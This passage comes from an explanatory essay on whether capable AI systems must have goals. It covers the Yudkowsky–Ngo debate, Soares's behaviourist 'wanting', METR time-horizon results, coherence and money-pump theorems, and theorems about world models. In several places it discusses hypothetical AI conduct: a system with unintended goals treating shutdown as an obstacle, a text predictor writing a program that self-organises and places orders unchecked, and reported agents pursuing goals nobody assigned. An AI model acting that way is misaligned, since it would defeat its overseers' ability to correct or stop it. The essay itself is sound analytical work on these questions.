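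Miłosz and colleagues tried to go further by having a Leela network play against itself without search, with winning as the reward. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and on forced mates in four moves from 77% to 81%. Its overall strength stayed the same or rose slightly. But the network had originally learned from search, and the new training improved on that knowledge without replacing it. The new solutions were mostly moves that the network had already ranked second or third, and it recovered none of the solutions it had originally given less than about a 5% chance.

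The objection therefore refutes the claim that chess skill of this kind has appeared without search at any stage, but not the claim that a system can act skilfully without searching at the time. Unlike Jones, the network isn't relaying anyone's moves, since almost every game soon reaches a position that no engine has labelled for it. Natural selection also shows that the earlier search didn't have to come from something with purposes.

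Miłosz and colleagues note that researchers have found evidence of look-ahead inside one of Leela's networks, so a network without explicit search may still search internally. Chess is also a single narrow domain. Even if a network could win every game without having a goal, it would remain unclear whether a system that can do almost anything could also lack goals.

### Prediction, services and a scientist without goals

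Several proposals aim for general capability without goals. The purest is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It takes every computer program that could have produced the data so far and averages their predictions, giving shorter programs more weight, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. After 0101010101, a program that repeats "01" predicts another 0. A program that prints those ten digits and then switches to all 1s also fits, but if it is 20 bits longer, it gets about a millionth of the weight.

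Nothing in this calculation ranks one future as better than another, so the predictor has no goal. The calculation is impossible to run, because no computer can check every program. The main worry about the ideal predictor is that some of the programs might describe worlds containing agents, who could predict accurately for a while in order to influence a later prediction. Researchers disagree about whether such programs would ever have enough weight to affect the predictions.

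The engineer Eric Drexler made a more practical proposal in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that AI could reach and exceed human ability as a large collection of services, each of which does a bounded task with bounded resources and then delivers its result. One service might read medical scans, another might design drugs, and others might develop new services. No single system would need wide-ranging goals. The main objection is that the collection as a whole might still have such goals. For example, if a company connects the services and adds a program that assigns them work until profits rise, the whole may pursue profit even though none of the parts do.

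*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it. It combines a world model, which generates theories about what causes what, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Bengio and colleagues don't think imitating people is a safe alternative, because people are agents and a system that imitates them may acquire their faults. One proposed use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail that would check the actions of more agentic systems.

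Bengio and colleagues recognise that agency might emerge unexpectedly and suggest ways to prevent it, but other people's use of the system is a harder problem. Someone could write a short program that lists possible actions, queries the Scientist AI about the result of each, and carries out the one predicted to be most profitable. The combination would be a direct optimiser with an excellent world model. Universal AI, a theoretical agent, similarly adds rewards and a choice of actions to Solomonoff's predictor. Genewein and colleagues treat this agent as the endpoint of machine intelligence.

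This objection supports the view that a system can be capable without having goals. The short program works only because the knowledge was already there without the goal. But the objection undermines the hope that capability and goals will stay separate once the system is in use.

### Superintelligent about chess

Jebari and Lundborg (2019), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, separate intelligence from general agency. They start from the belief–desire model of action, in which beliefs are like a map and desires are like destinations. Better beliefs help an agent get what it desires, but they can't supply the desires.

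They call a desire "productive" if it can guide behaviour in many situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive, because it leads to a desire for salad when the rabbit sees some. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, has only the desire to arrange pieces on a digital board into a winning position. If it had the more productive desire to win chess matches, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play.

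Their argument then runs as follows:

1. An agent is general to the extent that its desires are productive.
2. The world can correct an agent's beliefs, because they are supposed to fit the world. It can't correct desires in the same way.
3. New desires therefore come from existing ones, or from an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection.
4. A desire can't produce one that is more productive than itself. Wanting a winning position can lead to wanting to move a pawn, but not to wanting paper clips.
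5. So a specialised agent can't become a general one by itself, however intelligent it becomes.

Jebari and Lundborg define intelligence as an agent's ability to change the world according to its desires. AlphaZero therefore counts as superintelligent at chess. A cat is a much more general agent but is not superintelligent.

One critic answered that this definition makes intelligence too easy to achieve, since a rock would be superintelligent if its goal were to behave like a rock. Legg and Hutter's definition avoids this problem because it counts more than the goals a system happens to have. AlphaZero would therefore score badly on it, as Deep Blue does.

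The critic's more important point is that desires can come from something other than earlier desires. Otherwise, no AI could acquire its first one. Training changes the system itself. A network that begins with random settings wants nothing, but after enough training it may want to win at the computer game StarCraft. More varied training might produce a general agent in the same way. Jebari and Lundborg could call training an outside influence, which their third step allows. But nearly every modern AI system is a product of training, so their conclusion would then rule out very little.

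It is also hard to tell a narrow desire from a lack of knowledge. AlphaZero has no beliefs about people, so it would behave the same way whether it wanted winning positions on a digital board or victory in chess matches generally. Jebari and Lundborg attribute desires only where this helps predict behaviour, and AlphaZero's behaviour doesn't favour either description. They admit that a machine could have a productive desire and seem specialised only because it knows so little. They think nobody is likely to build one by mistake, but leave the full argument for another occasion.

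### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi appears to hold the opposite view. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he argues that systems such as ChatGPT can act successfully without any intelligence. In his view, engineers have separated the ability to complete a task from the need to be intelligent.

Most of the conflict comes from how Floridi uses the words "intelligence" and "agency". Intelligence, for him, involves understanding, which is close to what Block said his table lacked and to what Dennett calls comprehension. Agency requires a system to interact with its surroundings, change its own state and adapt, but not to represent a goal. Judged by results alone, a language model is quite intelligent. Floridi would probably agree about the results and deny only that the model produces them through understanding. His thesis is therefore compatible with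 high capability and low intentionality, despite its title.

### What people are likely to build

Amortised systems have a strong commercial advantage because each answer takes so little computation. Millidge expects this to favour advanced systems that rely mostly on learned mappings, with some direct optimisation added, though he says he is highly uncertain. Jebari and Lundborg cite the economist Robin Hanson among those who doubt that anyone will deliberately build general agency into AI. Bengio and colleagues are less optimistic. They think the industry's current direction leads towards powerful agents, and they present the Scientist AI as an alternative.

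Customers will probably want agents. A customer who wants to travel will usually pay more for a booked trip than for an accurate list of flights, and an assistant that has to ask permission at every step saves less time. Some researchers also argue that long and difficult tasks require a system to pursue goals. If they are right, companies that want to automate those tasks will have to use agents.

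Training a system to answer with little computation also requires many good examples. In chess, Stockfish could supply them by labelling billions of positions. Nobody has a similar collection of cures for untreatable diseases or proofs of open conjectures, so a person or a machine still has to search for them. That search could be as narrow as Stockfish's, with people deciding what to look for and what to do with the results. But the problems for which people most want a more capable system are often the ones with the fewest examples to learn from.

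## Do long and difficult tasks require a system that pursues goals?

A system looking for a new cure has no finished examples to copy, and some of its experiments will fail for reasons nobody foresaw. Yudkowsky argues that a system able to get past such failures is very likely to pursue goals. In September 2021, he debated this at length online with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who thought that a system could understand the world much better than people do while being much less of an agent. Nate Soares, who moderated the debate, gives a shorter version of Yudkowsky's argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023).

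In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), Yudkowsky asks people not to call what he told Ngo his "main argument", because he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions.

### The argument from difficulty

Taken together, Yudkowsky's replies and Soares's post give the following argument:

1. A long and difficult task in the real world meets obstacles that nobody can list in advance.
2. A fixed set of instructions will therefore fail, because it has no answer to an obstacle that its author didn't foresee.
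3. To get past each obstacle, a system has to choose new actions by their likely results, while still aiming at the same outcome.
4. A system that does this reliably will reach the outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles.
5. Such a system behaves as if it wants the outcome.

So a system that reliably completes long and difficult tasks behaves as if it wants something.

The second premise is true even when people can foresee each obstacle separately. Suppose a project has 40 points at which any one of three things might happen. Complete instructions would have to cover about 12 billion billion (3⁴⁰) sequences of events. The same exponential growth made Block's table of conversations impossible to build. Yudkowsky contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who can pursue a simple goal by working out what the situation requires, with a book of regulations, which would need an unmanageable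 number of rules to achieve as much.

The third premise is weaker, because a system can handle a new situation without comparing its options. The chess networks described earlier choose good moves in positions they have never encountered. Yudkowsky accepts that a cat may do something similar. When it fails to catch a mouse, its brain changes slightly, and next time it may just follow the changed pattern. He still counts this as selecting actions by their results, because past results shaped the pattern. That seems fair when the cat hunts another mouse, which will behave much like earlier ones, but less so when a system faces an obstacle unlike any in its past and a response has to be worked out at the time.

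One reader of Soares's post accepted the argument for plans, which have to work even when something unexpected happens, but not for designs. They thought a system could design an excellent rocket without having to recover from setbacks.

### What counts as wanting

Soares says that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He makes no claim about what happens inside the AI. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to say so if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

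The argument therefore reaches a conclusion about intentionality only on the descriptive reading. Soares's definition is also close to Flint's definition of an optimising system, which covers trees and balls rolling downhill. Soares can reply that wanting comes in degrees and that a ball overcomes very few kinds of obstacle.

Chess shows why the range of obstacles matters. Soares says that a chess program has a limited want of this kind, because it steers the board towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* objected that the program does nothing if someone flips over the board. If the program counts as wanting to win, wanting is harmless, and if it doesn't, a system can plan well without wanting. This objection refutes any claim that all planning involves broad wants. But a system that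 runs a company will meet obstacles such as people, rivals and broken equipment, so it must handle a wider range of them than a chess program does.

### From finishing a task to having lasting goals

Suppose an assistant organises a conference. When the hall floods it finds another, and when a speaker falls ill it invites a replacement. For that week, it behaves as if it wants the conference to take place. The organisers then change their minds and ask it to cancel everything, and it cancels the bookings just as diligently. This assistant satisfies all five premises. To conclude that it has stable goals beyond the task, we would need another premise:

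6. What keeps the system aiming at an outcome during a task is a goal that stays with it afterwards, whatever people ask it to do next.

Soares also claims, with what he describes as "even less argument", that the outcome a system learns to pursue is very unlikely to be exactly the one its developers intended. Like Hubinger and colleagues, he gives the example of human evolution, which left people wanting good meals and admiring friends rather than as many descendants as possible. An AI with unintended goals might treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle.

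The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objects that this argument shifts between two meanings of "want". His test is to take a system that is good at answering "Which action would get the most X?" and ask it the same question about Y. If it answers equally well, it is using a general ability to predict consequences, and its user can change what it "wants" by changing the prompt. In Flint's terms, it is easy to retarget. Arguments that AI is dangerous depend on people being unable to control what it wants, so they need premise 6 as well as the first five.

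Another participant in the LessWrong discussion replied to the point that complete plans are too large. They said people can ask the system for the best next action, see what happens, and ask again.

One defender of Soares replied that a system which wants whatever its prompt asks for still wants something, and that whether people can control what it wants is a separate question. This is a fair defence of the claim in Soares's title, but on this reading the claim doesn't establish that the system has lasting or hidden goals.

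The human example gives premise 6 some support, because natural selection did produce creatures with lasting desires. But people also have many wants that come and go. A participant in the LessWrong discussion compared these to a pie business that opens when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't, without trying to preserve itself. Another replied that such wants serve more persistent ones, such as the desire for money or status. Even a lasting goal may not determine what a system does. A reviewer of Soares's post pointed out that an AI could want to finish a long project and also want to act with integrity, and that the second want could be stronger.

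### Ngo's reply

Ngo's case rests on how people train AI. Humans evolved in a harsh environment where they had to survive and compete for power, so he thinks human ambition is a poor guide to the goals of a system trained mainly to predict text or solve mathematical problems. He cites GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which could do some reasoning without being much of an agent. He also thinks the ability to pursue goals comes in degrees. A system trained on experiments lasting a few hours might interpret data brilliantly but lose track of what it was doing after a week, because nobody had trained it to remember for that long.

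Yudkowsky answered that a system could in principle drive red cars but not blue ones, but the first good driver of red cars that training finds will almost certainly be able to drive both. He thinks that proving theorems, doing science and gaining power similarly have much in common, and that people underestimate this because they don't know how the abilities work. Ngo replied that people who lack this knowledge can also mistake separate abilities for one. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who didn't know about eyes and ears would assume that anything able to see could also hear.

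They disagreed less about mathematics. Yudkowsky said that people who prove theorems pursue goals, since they set out to prove smaller results as steps towards the theorem. Yet he thought it plausible that a machine could become superhuman at formal proofs without being an agent, by combining a huge number of shallow patterns with a search. He considered science harder to separate from agency, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments that will distinguish between them. Planning such an experiment involves choosing an action for its results. He accepted that analysing data someone else had collected would be less dangerous.

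In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo starts by observing that AI has met several "grand challenges", including chess, with systems far less general than people had expected to need. This is good evidence that researchers overestimate how much generality a task requires, but chess has fixed rules and so meets the first premise only weakly. Ngo and Yudkowsky also discussed whether "consequentialism", Yudkowsky's word for selecting actions by their results, might mislead people about future AI. Recursive self-improvement had featured heavily in Yudkowsky's earlier arguments, yet AI had become powerful without it. Yudkowsky replied that consequentialism was a separate and much simpler idea.

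### How strong is the pressure?

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, accepts that there are pressures towards goal-directedness but argues that nobody knows how strong they are. Customers want systems that can carry out a given objective, and some theorists argue that a system with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent. Grace says that a finite pressure may take a long time to have much effect, and that how much goal-directedness would cause a disaster is also an empirical question.

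She imagines a household robot that runs on an enormous number of reflexes, such as going north whenever it is in the hallway. It might keep a house tidy without ever looking for new ways to do so or trying to become more consistent. She places such systems on a spectrum, with a thermostat near one end and a machine that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit near the other.

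Developers also have commercial reasons to stop well short of extreme goal-directedness. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways, and customers who can't state exactly what they want will suffer if a machine pursues their stated goal too far. Grace therefore expects the most profitable systems to be moderately goal-directed.

She says her robot wouldn't reliably succeed in novel circumstances, so it isn't a counterexample to Soares. She objects instead to the prediction that AI in general will become strongly goal-directed. The argument from difficulty applies to only a small part of useful work if most of that work is like tidying a house, but to much more of it if companies compete to automate research and management.

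### A plan that acts like an agent

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac (2022) imagines a text predictor that has no wants and no memory between uses, can think for the equivalent of about ten seconds at a time, and never learned to gather resources. Its user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When he asks for a better way, it writes a short program that would prompt the predictor for ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and then run all the code.

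To write this program, the model only needs to recognise that language models can write code, so a program that uses one is a good answer to the question. It doesn't need to want paperclips or to become an agent.

In the story, the user reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac writes that if the user had run it, the program might have crashed or placed a great many orders. Or one use of the model might have detected that the others were poorly coordinated and written code to organise them. The growing collection of programs could then have kept records, recovered from errors and improved itself, even though the underlying model was no more capable than before. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from the quality of the answers, and that agents are just an effective means a good answer can use.

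The first half of this story requires very little, and developers now often connect language models to programs that call them repeatedly. The second half is much more speculative because every step depends on untested code working. Veedrac also admits that the user could easily decline to run the program. An agent that wanted it to run would have tried to persuade him, so the system's lack of wants made him safer.

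Ngo had asked Yudkowsky about a similar possibility, in which a planner takes a description of a situation and a goal and outputs a plan. Yudkowsky thought a planner that dealt only with hypothetical situations might be somewhat safer than an agent. But in his view, "What's consequentialist isn't the system that does the work, it's the work". If someone describes the real situation to the planner and follows its plan, the effects are much like those of an agent.

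### Where the intentionality lies

Veedrac's program contains a statement of its goal, to get the most paperclips by tomorrow. If someone changed "paperclips" to "staples", everything the program did would change accordingly. But the program can't do anything until a computer runs it, and it can't predict what would produce more paperclips without querying the model. The program is like the memory location that stores a robot's destination.

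The model supplies the predictions, and would supply them just as readily if the goal were to make staples. It has no goal between uses. During a use, it may briefly represent the goal in its prompt, and Veedrac accepts that the model had to consider what the program would achieve in order to write it. The model's behaviour alone doesn't show how much that representation guided its answer.

The running combination has much more intentionality than the model or the program alone. On the descriptive reading, we can predict that it will look for another supplier if the first runs out, because it behaves as if it wants paperclips. On the causal reading, a stored goal and predictions about how to reach it together determine what it does. So a difficult task may need a system that pursues a goal, even though its most capable part has no lasting goal. A commenter on Soares's post thinks the same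 is common in corporations, which can achieve long-term aims that few of their parts care about. The collections of AI services described earlier would work similarly.

This division may not last. Having a simple program manage a clever model is inefficient, so developers have a reason to let the model make more of the decisions. If they also train the model on how well it and the program together complete long tasks, the model itself may learn to keep returning to a target. Whether it would keep any particular target after the task ends is a separate question.

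### Tasks that take many hours

In 2023, Soares could point out that AI was poor at long tasks and showed little sign of wanting anything. AI is no longer poor at long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4, from 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR had put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

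These results weaken Ngo's suggestion that powerful systems might lose track of what they are doing over long periods. His suggestion applied only if nobody trained them to keep track, and developers have had strong reasons to do so. If the models also recover when something goes wrong, they want their tasks done in Soares's sense. METR's figures don't establish whether they recover, because a task can take a person all day and contain few surprises. Testing the correlation that Soares predicts would also require measuring how wanting changes as tasks get longer, which METR's figures don't show.

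One participant in the LessWrong discussion tried to make the disagreement testable. He gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI could write novels that judges liked at least as often as a random novel from an American bookstore. He thought it could probably do so while remaining as much of a tool as GPT-4. Others answered that nobody knew how to measure how much of a tool an AI was, which was the point in dispute.

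*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) offers some evidence for the third premise. The researchers built simple tests of abilities such as persistence and adaptability, and compared AI agents' scores with their results on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. Scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench results, where 1 is a perfect correlation. We would expect this if long tasks depend on adapting to obstacles. However, the researchers call their results preliminary, and better models tend to do better on most tests, so adaptability may not have caused the higher SWE-bench scores. An agent can also adapt well to obstacles in whatever task it is given.

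In 2026, developers reported that some AI agents had pursued goals that nobody had assigned to them. This is evidence against the idea that such systems want only what their prompts ask for. But an agent can adopt an unassigned goal as a means to its assigned task, so supporting premise 6 would require evidence that the agent kept the goal after the task was over.

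## What do theorems on coherence and world models prove?

The argument from difficulty is informal, and whether its premises hold depends on what tasks and training are like. Some researchers have looked for firmer support in mathematics. Theorems about preferences seem to show that an agent with inconsistent preferences will end up worse off, and more recent theorems show that an agent able to achieve many goals must know how its world works.

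### Paying to go in a circle

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson begins his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments* with a job candidate in 1955. The dean offers contract A, a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The candidate prefers contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000, because the salary is much higher, and gives the dean $20 to swap A for C. Suppose there is also a contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500. The candidate prefers B to C and A to B, because in each case the higher rank is worth more to them than the extra $500. Two more swaps at $20 each take the candidate from C to B and then back to A, $60 poorer. Philosophers call someone who can lose money this way a money pump.

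Yudkowsky makes the same argument with pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. The fault lies only in the combination of preferences, since there is nothing wrong with liking onions better than pineapple. The argument also works without a corrupt dean. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an online explainer, uses AI researcher Steve Omohundro's example of someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. This person will waste money on taxis even if nobody tries to exploit them.

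### From consistent preferences to expected utility

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about choices between lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. It has four conditions, or axioms:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
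- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when the chance of X is high enough, and worse than Y when it is low enough.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U such that the agent prefers X to Y exactly when

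Σ P_X(o) × U(o) > Σ P_Y(o) × U(o)

where P_X(o) is the probability that lottery X leads to outcome o, and the sum covers every outcome.

Suppose someone prefers going to Greece over going to Wales, and going to Wales over staying at home. We can give Greece a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. If they are indifferent between Wales and a gamble with a 70% chance of Greece and a 30% chance of home, Wales must have a utility of 0.7. We can then predict that they will prefer a 40% chance of Greece to a 50% chance of Wales, with home as the alternative in both cases, because the expected utilities are 0.40 and 0.35. No such numbers exist for the job candidate, since A would need a higher utility than B, B than C, and C than A.

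People have used results like this to infer that a capable AI will look like a utility maximiser. They argue as follows:

1. An agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.
2. A sufficiently advanced agent won't choose dominated strategies.
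3. So we will be able to describe it as maximising expected utility.

They often add that such an agent will appear to pursue goals, gather resources and resist attempts to shut it down.

### Any behaviour maximises something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objects that the conclusion is true of everything. For any system, we can define

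U(h, a) = 1 if the system takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

where h is everything that has happened so far.

A robot arm that twitches left, left, right, over and over, can be described as a perfect utility maximiser. The utility function gives it a point for each twitch that follows this pattern, so the arm gets the highest possible score at every step. But we made up the function to fit the arm's behaviour, just as we can make up beliefs for Dennett's lectern, so maximising it gives the arm no intentionality on the descriptive reading.

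An arm whose goal was to twitch as many times as possible would have a reason to protect its power supply, unlike the original arm, which receives the maximum score whatever it does when someone tries to unplug it.

We can defend the job candidate in the same way, because they may have wanted exactly that sequence of swaps and payments. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives a more natural example, in which a traveller pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't used the traveller as a money pump, because the traveller wanted to spend some time in Paris.

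Shah's objection works against inferring goal-directedness from the theorem alone. One reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that the objection is technically sound but argues that a system worth modelling as a utility maximiser will seem goal-directed. This is plausible, and close to how Orseau and colleagues compare agents with devices. But it changes the question from whether some utility function fits to whether a useful one does, and the theorem doesn't address the second question.

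To get a substantive conclusion, we need a reason to think that the system has preferences about results, such as money or finished work, rather than about the exact history of its own movements. Training could provide that reason. If developers reward a system for its results, it will get less reward when it goes round in circles, so training will tend to remove that behaviour. But this argument depends on how developers train AI and doesn't follow from the axioms.

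### Do the theorems assume their conclusion?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems*. He argues that none of the theorems people cite for the first premise proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. "Dutch book" arguments show that someone with inconsistent probabilities can accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences.

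Thornley's objection covers the other coherence theorems as well as von Neumann and Morgenstern's. A reviewer of Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* complains, fairly in some cases, that critics often know only von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which the essay never mentions.

Money pumps are supposed to show that an agent who breaks an axiom will lose something. Thornley replies that these arguments rest on assumptions of their own and are weakest on completeness. In his example, someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still have no preference, they have what he calls a preferential gap, which completeness forbids.

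An agent with a preferential gap could be exploited if it accepted every swap it had no preference against. It might trade the egg and a dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. Thornley proposes a policy under which the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent would then keep the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar it gave up. This policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that those preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades. It also prevents every money pump for completeness.

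This defeats the claim that an advanced agent must have complete preferences, although it doesn't show that advanced AI systems will have incomplete ones. It also weakens the case for the other three axioms, because Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for those axioms assume completeness.

Thornley holds that we can't describe an agent with gaps as maximising expected utility, and Shah holds that we can describe anything that way. Both can be right because they count different things as outcomes. Thornley's agent refuses the egg if it has already given up the egg and a dollar, but might accept it if it had only ever owned the album. No ranking of eggs, albums and dollars explains both choices, but a ranking of whole histories can. So every agent satisfies the axioms when outcomes are whole histories, though a capable agent may break them when outcomes are things like eggs.

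### A pressure of unknown strength

Grace thinks that Shah's objection overlooks what happens inside a system. Her example is an assistant that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then saves $1 by accepting an evenings-only deal, so the user pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes. If the assistant actually prefers its user to have a gym membership, ideally a better one, and more money, but weighs these inconsistently from one choice to the next, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. This is true even though an observer could always say that it wanted this exact sequence.

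She also compares two parked cars. In one, a couple are enjoying a chat. In the other, a couple are arguing over whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars behave identically for now, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settle their argument. Similarly, a system whose preferences conflict may change in ways we can't see from its present behaviour.

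Pressure towards coherence can come from the system itself, from developers who correct wasteful behaviour, or from competition with more consistent systems. Grace expects the resulting preferences to resemble the original ones. A creature that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen will probably settle on about twelve, rather than come to want one elaborate sequence of trades. It will then pursue its goals more effectively because it no longer works against itself.

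This is a good answer to the claim that coherence arguments imply nothing about behaviour, but the strength of the pressure remains unknown. After hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, people still violate the independence axiom in the Allais paradox. Many would take a certain $1 million over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, yet prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that the pressure applies only to things with preferences.

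The arguments therefore show only that if a system already has conflicting preferences about results, it or its developers often have a reason to make them more consistent. They don't show that a capable system will have preferences about results, which we would need to show to establish intentionality on the causal reading.

### Adapting to a changed world

Theorems about world models show what a system must represent internally, given what it can do. *World model* is a loose term, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses ranging from video generators to learned simulators. Here it means an internal representation that a system can use to predict the results of its actions.

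*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that the "good regulator theorem" of 1970 proves only that there is a best controller whose response is determined by the state of the system. Such a controller could do the same thing in every state, so the theorem does not prove that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it, though people often cite it as proof of this.

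Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result about agents that cope with distribution shift, which is a change in how often things happen or occur together. Suppose a doctor relies on fever to detect infection, then moves to a ward where every patient has taken a drug that lowers fever but doesn't treat the infection. A doctor who knows only that fever and infection occur together will miss many infected patients. To adapt without trial and error, the doctor has to know that infection causes fever.

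The theorem proves the converse, that good decisions imply causal knowledge. Suppose it is worthwhile for a doctor to treat everyone on a ward without examining them if more than a third are infected. A contaminated drip then infects a randomly chosen share of the patients, whether or not they were already infected, and someone tells the doctor the size of that share. If the doctor starts treating everyone when it passes one-sixth, the normal infection rate must be 20%, because 1/6 + (5/6 × 20%) = 1/3. An observer who finds where the best decision switches under many mixtures of such changes can reconstruct the causes of everything that affects the agent's utility, including things the agent never observes.

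The result covers almost all environments, but it rests on a strong assumption, that the agent makes the best decision after changes to any relevant part of its surroundings. If its decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the reconstruction is slightly inaccurate and may miss weak causes. Richens and Everitt also take the utility function as given and assume that the decision doesn't alter the environment, though they expect the proof to extend to cases where it does.

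They conclude that robust control requires "understanding", in the sense of a causal model. This is compatible with Dennett's competence without comprehension, because the theorem doesn't apply to the caddis fly larva. The larva only has to catch food in the kinds of stream where its ancestors lived, and it would not adapt to arbitrary changes in how water and food behave.

### Recovering a world model from choices

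In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues keep the environment the same and vary the goal. Their agent receives a goal, sees the state of the environment and chooses an action. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as cleaning the kitchen and then returning to the charger, or a choice between several sequences. The goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The environment has a finite number of states, its rules don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

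Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door 70% of the time, and the door closes again afterwards. We don't know the 70% figure, but we can give the robot goals and watch its choices. We ask it to achieve either of the following:

- turn left, then press the button ten times and have the door open at most r times;
- turn right, then press the button ten times and have the door open more than r times.

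Once the robot has turned, the result depends on the door. The robot does best by picking the more likely alternative, so its first move shows which one it is aiming for. We repeat the question with different values of r.

| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
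| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The robot switches from right to left at r = 7, which would happen only if the true probability were between about 65% and 74%. With 100 presses instead of ten, the range would be about one percentage point wide. If we repeated the procedure for every state, action and result, we could build a complete model of the environment from the robot's choices alone.

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues require only that the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that the error in the recovered probability is then limited by

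|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

- P is the true probability that an action in a given state leads to a given next state.
- P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices.
- n is the greatest depth of goal at which the agent meets the standard.
- δ is the maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent.

For the door, where P is 0.7, the limits in percentage points are:

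| Goal depth, n | Error limit when δ = 0.1 | Error limit when δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 22 | 65 |
| 101 | 7 | 20 |
| 1,001 | 2 | 6 |

Making the goals about a hundred times longer cuts the limit to a tenth. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must therefore have an accurate model if it maintains that standard on very long goals. However, the agent could still be badly wrong about rare events. If the door opened once in a thousand presses, the limit for n = 101 and δ = 0.1 would be almost five times the probability of its opening.

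Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on increasing amounts of experience, and the average error fell at about the rate in the formula as the agents mastered longer goals. The error fell even though every agent violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals.

The original proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and can see the whole state of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and shows that a smaller set of goals is enough. For agents that choose at random, δ must be below one half, because if the robot tossed a coin to decide whether to turn left or right, it would have at least half the best possible chance of success without knowing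 anything about the door.

### What short-sighted agents escape

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if its goals concern only the result of its next action. Suppose the robot must choose between two buttons to open a door immediately. It presses the first whether the buttons' chances of working are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. Its choice shows which button is better but puts no limit on how likely either is to work. A system restricted to one-step goals can therefore be perfect at them with only a ranking of its actions. It might still have a world model, but we can't infer one from its success.

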